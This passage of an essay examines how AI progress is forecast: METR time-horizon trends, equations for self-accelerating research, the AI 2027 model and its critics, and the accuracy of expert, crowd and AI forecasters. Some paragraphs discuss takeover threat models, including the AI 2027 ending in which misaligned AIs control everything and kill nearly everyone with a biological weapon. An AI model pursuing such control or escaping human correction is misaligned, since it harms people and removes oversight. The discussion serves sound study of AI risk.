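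The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take.

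In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut delays the projected date of a working-month horizon by one to two months. The correction also flattens the recent end of the curve, so the true doubling time since 2024 is probably somewhat longer than 89 days. METR has since warned that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it might not be possible to confirm a correct forecast of when models reach a working month.

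Relying on the longest record can be risky. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member writes that the doubling time since 2019 implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making forecasts, the writer already thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that growth has been faster since 2024 but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, whose share of computing can't grow forever.

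### Growth that runs away

In these examples the growth rate was uncertain but constant. A small change to the equation lets the rate itself rise as capability grows:

dx/dt = k × x^(1+ε)

Here *x* is capability and *k* sets the initial pace. If ε is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If ε is above 0, each doubling takes only 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as an error can climb through infinitely many sizes of whirl in a finite time. If *k* is 1 per year and *x* starts at 1, the solution is

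x(t) = (1 − εt)^(−1/ε)

which becomes infinite after 1/ε years.

| Time | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 148 | 315 | 1,024 |
| 9 years | 8,100 | 156,000 | 10 billion |
| Becomes infinite | never | after 20 years | after 10 years |

After one year the three curves differ by less than 6 per cent, so a forecaster with slightly noisy data could not tell which curve the system was following. A better measurement of the starting state would hardly help. If ε is 0.1, a starting value that is 1 per cent too low delays the forecast date by about four days, whereas wrongly assuming that ε is 0.05 delays it by ten years.

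No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before that date. It may still describe the preceding years. For AI, the dispute is about whether ε is above zero.

### Does AI research feed on itself strongly enough?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Later writers called the process *recursive self-improvement*. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips.

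Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. But the easiest discoveries usually come first, so later ones are harder to make. An *elasticity* can be used to compare these effects. It is the percentage rise in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent rise in another. Suppose that when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, the rate at which they improve rises by E per cent after all the feedback. If E is below 1, proportional growth slows down. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If E is above 1, proportional growth speeds up without further help. This is the runaway equation with E equal to 1 + ε.

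Their rough test of where AI stands has three steps.

1. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. A given percentage increase in effort has therefore brought about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
2. Multiplying efficiency by *e*, about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each index point must then raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

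Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is well below 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current gain.

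The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to between 7 and 8 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. At 2.5-fold it rises to about 18 per cent. Research effort may also be growing faster than the test assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

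So the test can't establish which side of the threshold AI is on. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, say the same in a METR note, *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They think the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They find no overwhelming argument that an acceleration would fizzle out, and they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

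Even if AI crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The total computing falls by only about half, because the other process still uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. Progress would also slow if better AI researchers still had to wait for computers to run their experiments.

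Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the threshold as a question of stability. He asks whether a small improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next round of development, much as epidemiologists ask how many people each patient infects:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much research productivity could rise with better AI, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements are amplified if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

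In Burtsev's simulations, only *a* changes. With no feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach broad human competence and another 72 to far surpass it. When *a* is 3, these periods are about 13 and 12 years. When it is 15, they are 4.5 years and less than half a year. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the range of behaviour, and says nobody has measured *a*. We therefore can't tell from the simulations which future is likely, but they show how two people could roughly agree about the first milestone and disagree enormously about what follows.

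Laboratories could also cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large at the other. With either laboratory alone, successive gains would shrink, but with both, each gain would lead to further gains totaling 1.1 times its size.

Fast progress is poor evidence that AI has crossed the threshold. More money and computing can speed up research without making it self-reinforcing, and a process that has just crossed the threshold may still look ordinary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI doing more of the research is not enough either, because the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes checking whether each system in a series helps produce a successor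 that can make a comparable improvement with less work.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. An accompanying computer model forecast when AI would be able to do any coding task as well as the best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons, and gave a little under half its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

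A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal attacked this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, all the later doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

after which the horizon is infinite. This is the runaway equation with ε at about 0.15. The 10 per cent matters greatly, since 5 per cent would double the 45 months to 90. Yet the original model gave this number no range of uncertainty, and titotal found little argument for it.

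On the accelerating curve, the forecast date also depends surprisingly little on how difficult the goal is. One forecaster on the team thought AI would need a horizon of a month and a half, and another thought ten years. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, AI would reach these two targets after about 45 and 73 months if the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. On the accelerating curve, it would reach them after about 29 and 37 months, so a target 80 times as long adds only eight months. These figures exclude a further speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research.

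A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035. This test is less damaging to the model than it looks, because it changes the law of growth as well as the starting point. It keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months, although a horizon that short would have taken about 17 years to double on the original curve.

Eli Lifland and his co-authors replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They corrected the faults that titotal and another critic had found, and a few they had found themselves. The corrections moved the median date in Lifland's version from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of such a coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent. But they rejected the main criticism, and said they should have given accelerating growth more weight.

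Their main argument is that an AI able to do every task people can, however long the task takes them, would by definition have an infinite time horizon. Steady doublings never reach infinity, so the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They add that going from tasks of 1,000 years to tasks of 2,000 years requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. Titotal doubted a similar claim about shorter tasks, because AI has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones to learn from.

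The argument from infinity supports some upward bend, if AI does eventually match people at everything. But it doesn't establish when the bend begins, or why each doubling should take 10 per cent less time. Titotal showed that many different curves fit the same record, and the model's developers agreed. They defend publishing it anyway, arguing that people have to make decisions about AI and that a flawed model with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair reason to build a model, but a date that moves by more than two years after corrections needs a wide margin. *The practical value of flawed models* also defends such work, although its author had set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code.

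### Can anyone predict a smarter agent?

Forecasts of what an advanced AI would do face another obstacle, which would remain even without chaos or an error in a growth rate. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of an agent smarter than they are, even if they know its goal. He gives a proof by contradiction. A person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

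Despite its broader wording, the proof rules out only predicting every decision by thought alone. Many decisions may still be easy to predict, such as a chess program's move when only one is legal. A person with an exact copy of the program and its inputs could also learn its decisions by running the copy. Such a person knows the law and the starting state but lacks the reasoning ability to work out the moves by thought alone. This is closest to lacking the first power of Laplace's demon, unlimited calculation.

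Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than guessing. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 described a balance between "the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

### Hard paths and easy endings

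Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this idea to the future of humanity in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They consider it a hard call when and how superhuman AI will arrive, but an easy call that everyone will die if anyone builds it with anything like present methods.

An outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it for more than one reason. The marble in the bowl reaches the bottom wherever it starts. A strong chess program beats a beginner because it responds to whatever the beginner does, so an unexpected move doesn't change the result. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim depends mainly on this second kind of stability. It also requires that very different goals lead to the same result for people. Yampolskiy states a version of this premise when he writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, whatever their final ones.

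Chess is an imperfect comparison. Programmers choose a chess program's goal, the rules define winning, and anyone can check a prediction against thousands of earlier games. There is no record of earlier superintelligences to check a forecast of this ending against.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, also thought the distant outcome might be easier to predict than the events before it. But he expected the world to settle into one of several attractors, depending on the values of the people who create the first superintelligence. If he is right, the system is multistable, and it would be easy to predict that the world will settle into some attractor but hard to predict which one, because that depends on the path it takes.

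Lifland makes a more limited claim in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He and his co-writers thought many of the story's details unlikely, and put the chance of AIs having the particular goals it gives them at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland calls this outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, so the weapon is only one way it could happen.

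That claim is plausible, but it applies only after the AIs are in control. Before then, the story's ending depends on whether a committee of officials and company staff votes to slow down. If it does, people survive, though the authors say this ending needs some luck. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance that misaligned AIs come to run everything, and a 95 per cent chance of extinction if they do, should put the chance of extinction by this route at about 29 per cent.

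Critics of the easy call can also point out that people respond to what they see, as a chess program does. Governments can regulate AI, companies can delay a release, and local opposition can stop data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 data centre projects being cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such corrections work only while people can still overrule the AI. How many chances people get before they lose that ability depends partly on whether AI research crosses the feedback threshold, because a sudden acceleration would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes.

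## Does averaging expert forecasts of AI make them reliable?

People who need to estimate when advanced AI will arrive often average the forecasts of many experts instead of choosing between rival growth curves. Averaging helps in weather forecasting because the forecasts in an ensemble err in different directions. Experts on AI may all err in the same direction, and averaging can't correct a shared error.

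### Which errors cancel

Suppose *n* people forecast the same quantity. Every forecast contains the same *bias*, *b*, plus a further error of typical size *s*. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's further errors, from 0 if unrelated to 1 if identical.

1. The error of the average is *b* plus the average of the *n* further errors.
2. Squaring the sum of the further errors gives *n* terms with an expected size of *s*², one for each person, and *n*(*n* − 1) cross terms with an expected size of ρ*s*².
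3. Dividing by *n*² and adding *b*² gives the expected squared error of the average:

b² + ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/n

Adding forecasters shrinks only the last term. If ρ is 0.6, the average of 100 forecasts keeps 60 per cent of the variance *s*² and all of the bias. Averaging ten forecasts already reduces the variance to 64 per cent, and averaging infinitely many does no better than averaging two independent ones.

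For example, suppose forecasts of the date of some milestone share a bias of five years too late, and each forecaster's further error is typically ten years. One forecaster is then typically wrong by 11.2 years. The average of 100 forecasts is typically wrong by 9.2 years if the correlation ρ between the further errors is 0.6, but by only 5.1 years if those errors are independent.

Nobody could detect the shared error from how much the forecasters disagree. Their dates would typically differ from their own average by about six years. Someone who assumed independent errors would divide this by √100 and conclude that the average was accurate to within about eight months.

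Experts on AI are likely to make the same errors because they read the same papers and test results, extend the same trend lines and know one another's forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Surveying more people would not have corrected the two mistakes behind this underestimate. The survey had given everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold.

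### How the crowds have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts and *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

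| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But better language models raise all four scores, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four. The superforecasters still gave that surprise a chance of at most 2.3 per cent. Both groups also greatly overestimated some technological progress. For example, they expected machines to capture at least 30 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, so they were not cautious about all new technology.

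Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon afterwards. The institute concluded that the median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

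A reader commented on the article that the test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33 per cent meant that it had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score reached, but the score exaggerates how much better the new model was.

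In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent chance of success, instead of 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. If it doubled every 196 days, the slowest of METR's estimates for the 50 per cent horizon, it would reach eight hours early in 2027. The experts must therefore have expected a sharp slowdown, which could still happen.

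Some crowds have forecast much more accurately. In the survey that missed AI revenue by almost half, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the best model reached 40.7 per cent. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the median was 88 per cent and the best model reached 80.9 per cent. The median was further off for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, at 62 per cent against a result of 82 per cent.

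The organisers recruited these forecasters mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. A crowd selected this way may have a different bias from a panel of academics, and a year of fast progress would favour its forecasts. But the forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the others, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the good results.

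### The averages move, and so does the question

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the researchers' median estimate of the year by which there is an even chance that it will have arrived.

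| Survey | Median forecast | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Late 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

If forecasters made full use of their evidence, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates are weak evidence that researchers react too slowly to progress, because three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and different people answered each survey. A date in the 2040s is not new either, since *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of around 2040 to 2050 before AI Impacts' first survey gave 2061.

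The wording of the question changes the answer far more than eight years of progress did. The late 2024 survey also asked when machines could do every occupation, and the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. But machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, these surveys give the two versions to different participants, and the occupation version has always produced later dates. At least one of the two medians must therefore have a large bias, which a bigger sample wouldn't remove.

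It is also hard to tell which way the choice of respondents shifts the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest sample of 1,580 people, only about one in ten of those invited, probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, having too few of them makes the dates too late.

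On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the change has been larger. According to Longterm Wiki, which is only a secondary source, the median forecast in 2020 was that general AI was 50 years away, and it later moved to 2031. In July 2026, Metaculus's own question list gave October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one, so here too the date depends on the definition.

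### What a median date leaves out

The institute's expert panel gave 2050 as its median year for *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. Under its definition, a system must be available for anyone to buy, cost at most five times as much as a person, and outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could transform many industries without meeting that standard.

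The 2050 estimate is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they eventually do so by then, the experts put the chance of agreement at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20, 40 and 60 per cent, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent around 2057. This date is approximate because multiplying the medians of two separate answers doesn't necessarily give the median of their product.

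Even the institute once misreported a result of this kind. It had asked what percentage of its panellists would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matched reality. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent, and the first report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" gives no chance to a majority choosing it. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel.

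A single date also hides how the forecasts are distributed. Suppose half of a panel expects AI research to speed itself up and predicts AGI around 2030, while the other half expects slower growth and predicts it around 2070. The mean is about 2050, which nobody expects. The median is no more reliable, because a few people changing their minds can move it by decades. If 51 of 100 panelists say 2070 and the other 49 say 2030, the median is 2070, but if two of the 51 switch to 2030, the median becomes 2030.

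A planner who assumed a bell curve centred on the mean, with a standard deviation of ten years, would put the chance of AGI before 2035 at about 7 per cent, but someone who thinks either half of the panel is equally likely to be right should put it at about 50 per cent. Averaging the forecasters' probabilities for each year, instead of their dates, keeps a peak for each half of the panel.

The spread between experts' central dates also understates the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

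Forecasts have no meaningful average date when some experts think the event has already happened and others think it never will. In October 2026 the website Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent said AGI already exists and 4 per cent said nobody can build it. The poll defined AGI, so the respondents must disagree about what today's systems can do or about how to apply the definition.

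### What averaging still gains

Averaging does guarantee a squared error no larger than the one expected from picking a forecaster at random. This is because, on any question, the squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If one person says 2030, another says 2070 and the truth is 2045, their squared errors are 225 and 625, which average 425. The variance of the two dates is 400, so the squared error of their mean, 2050, is 25. Some individuals may do better than the average, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

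In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, and that rule works well for them.

Accuracy also falls as forecasts look further ahead. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 300 days is a small part of the time to 2050.

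There is little evidence about whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, so giving more weight to the best short-range forecasters would not clearly favour either side of the argument about AI risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that accuracy feedback on long-range questions comes slowly. The tournament's next group of questions won't resolve until 2030.

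### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become competitive with skilled human forecasters at short-range forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model on its ForecastBench test, where lower is better. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters.

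Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts in teams. The institute itself says its adjustment for the age of the human forecasts becomes less reliable over time. *The copier line* (2026) adds that half of the superforecasters' overall score rests on just 57 questions from forecasting platforms. Failing to find a difference with so few questions is weak evidence that there isn't one.

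In more recent live contests, a team of Metaculus's best human forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarters between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's analyses up to May. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake these forecasters by mid-2027. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The cup's questions cover only about four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters. A forecaster who works with one of the AI firms calls such successes "more like exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

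AI systems make it cheap to average many forecasts. One firm delivers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while a forecast from a group of superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. But runs of similar models are not independent. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. If the errors of a hundred runs have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, averaging them removes only about a tenth of the variance.

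The builders of the best systems try to reduce this correlation. In one Metaculus contest, 86 per cent of the winners combined several forecasts, and one successful builder added the model Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models. Even a less accurate forecaster can help. If two forecasts each have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their average has a variance of 0.95. Replacing one with an independent forecast whose variance is 1.5 lowers this to about 0.63.

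Builders of a forecasting system can also use its past errors to correct a recurring bias, as weather forecasters can with ensembles. In Metaculus's analysis, this correction lowered the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. It requires many resolved questions of a similar kind, and there are none about the arrival of AGI.

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers interviewed in the article expect gradual improvement, but think the systems are still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions.
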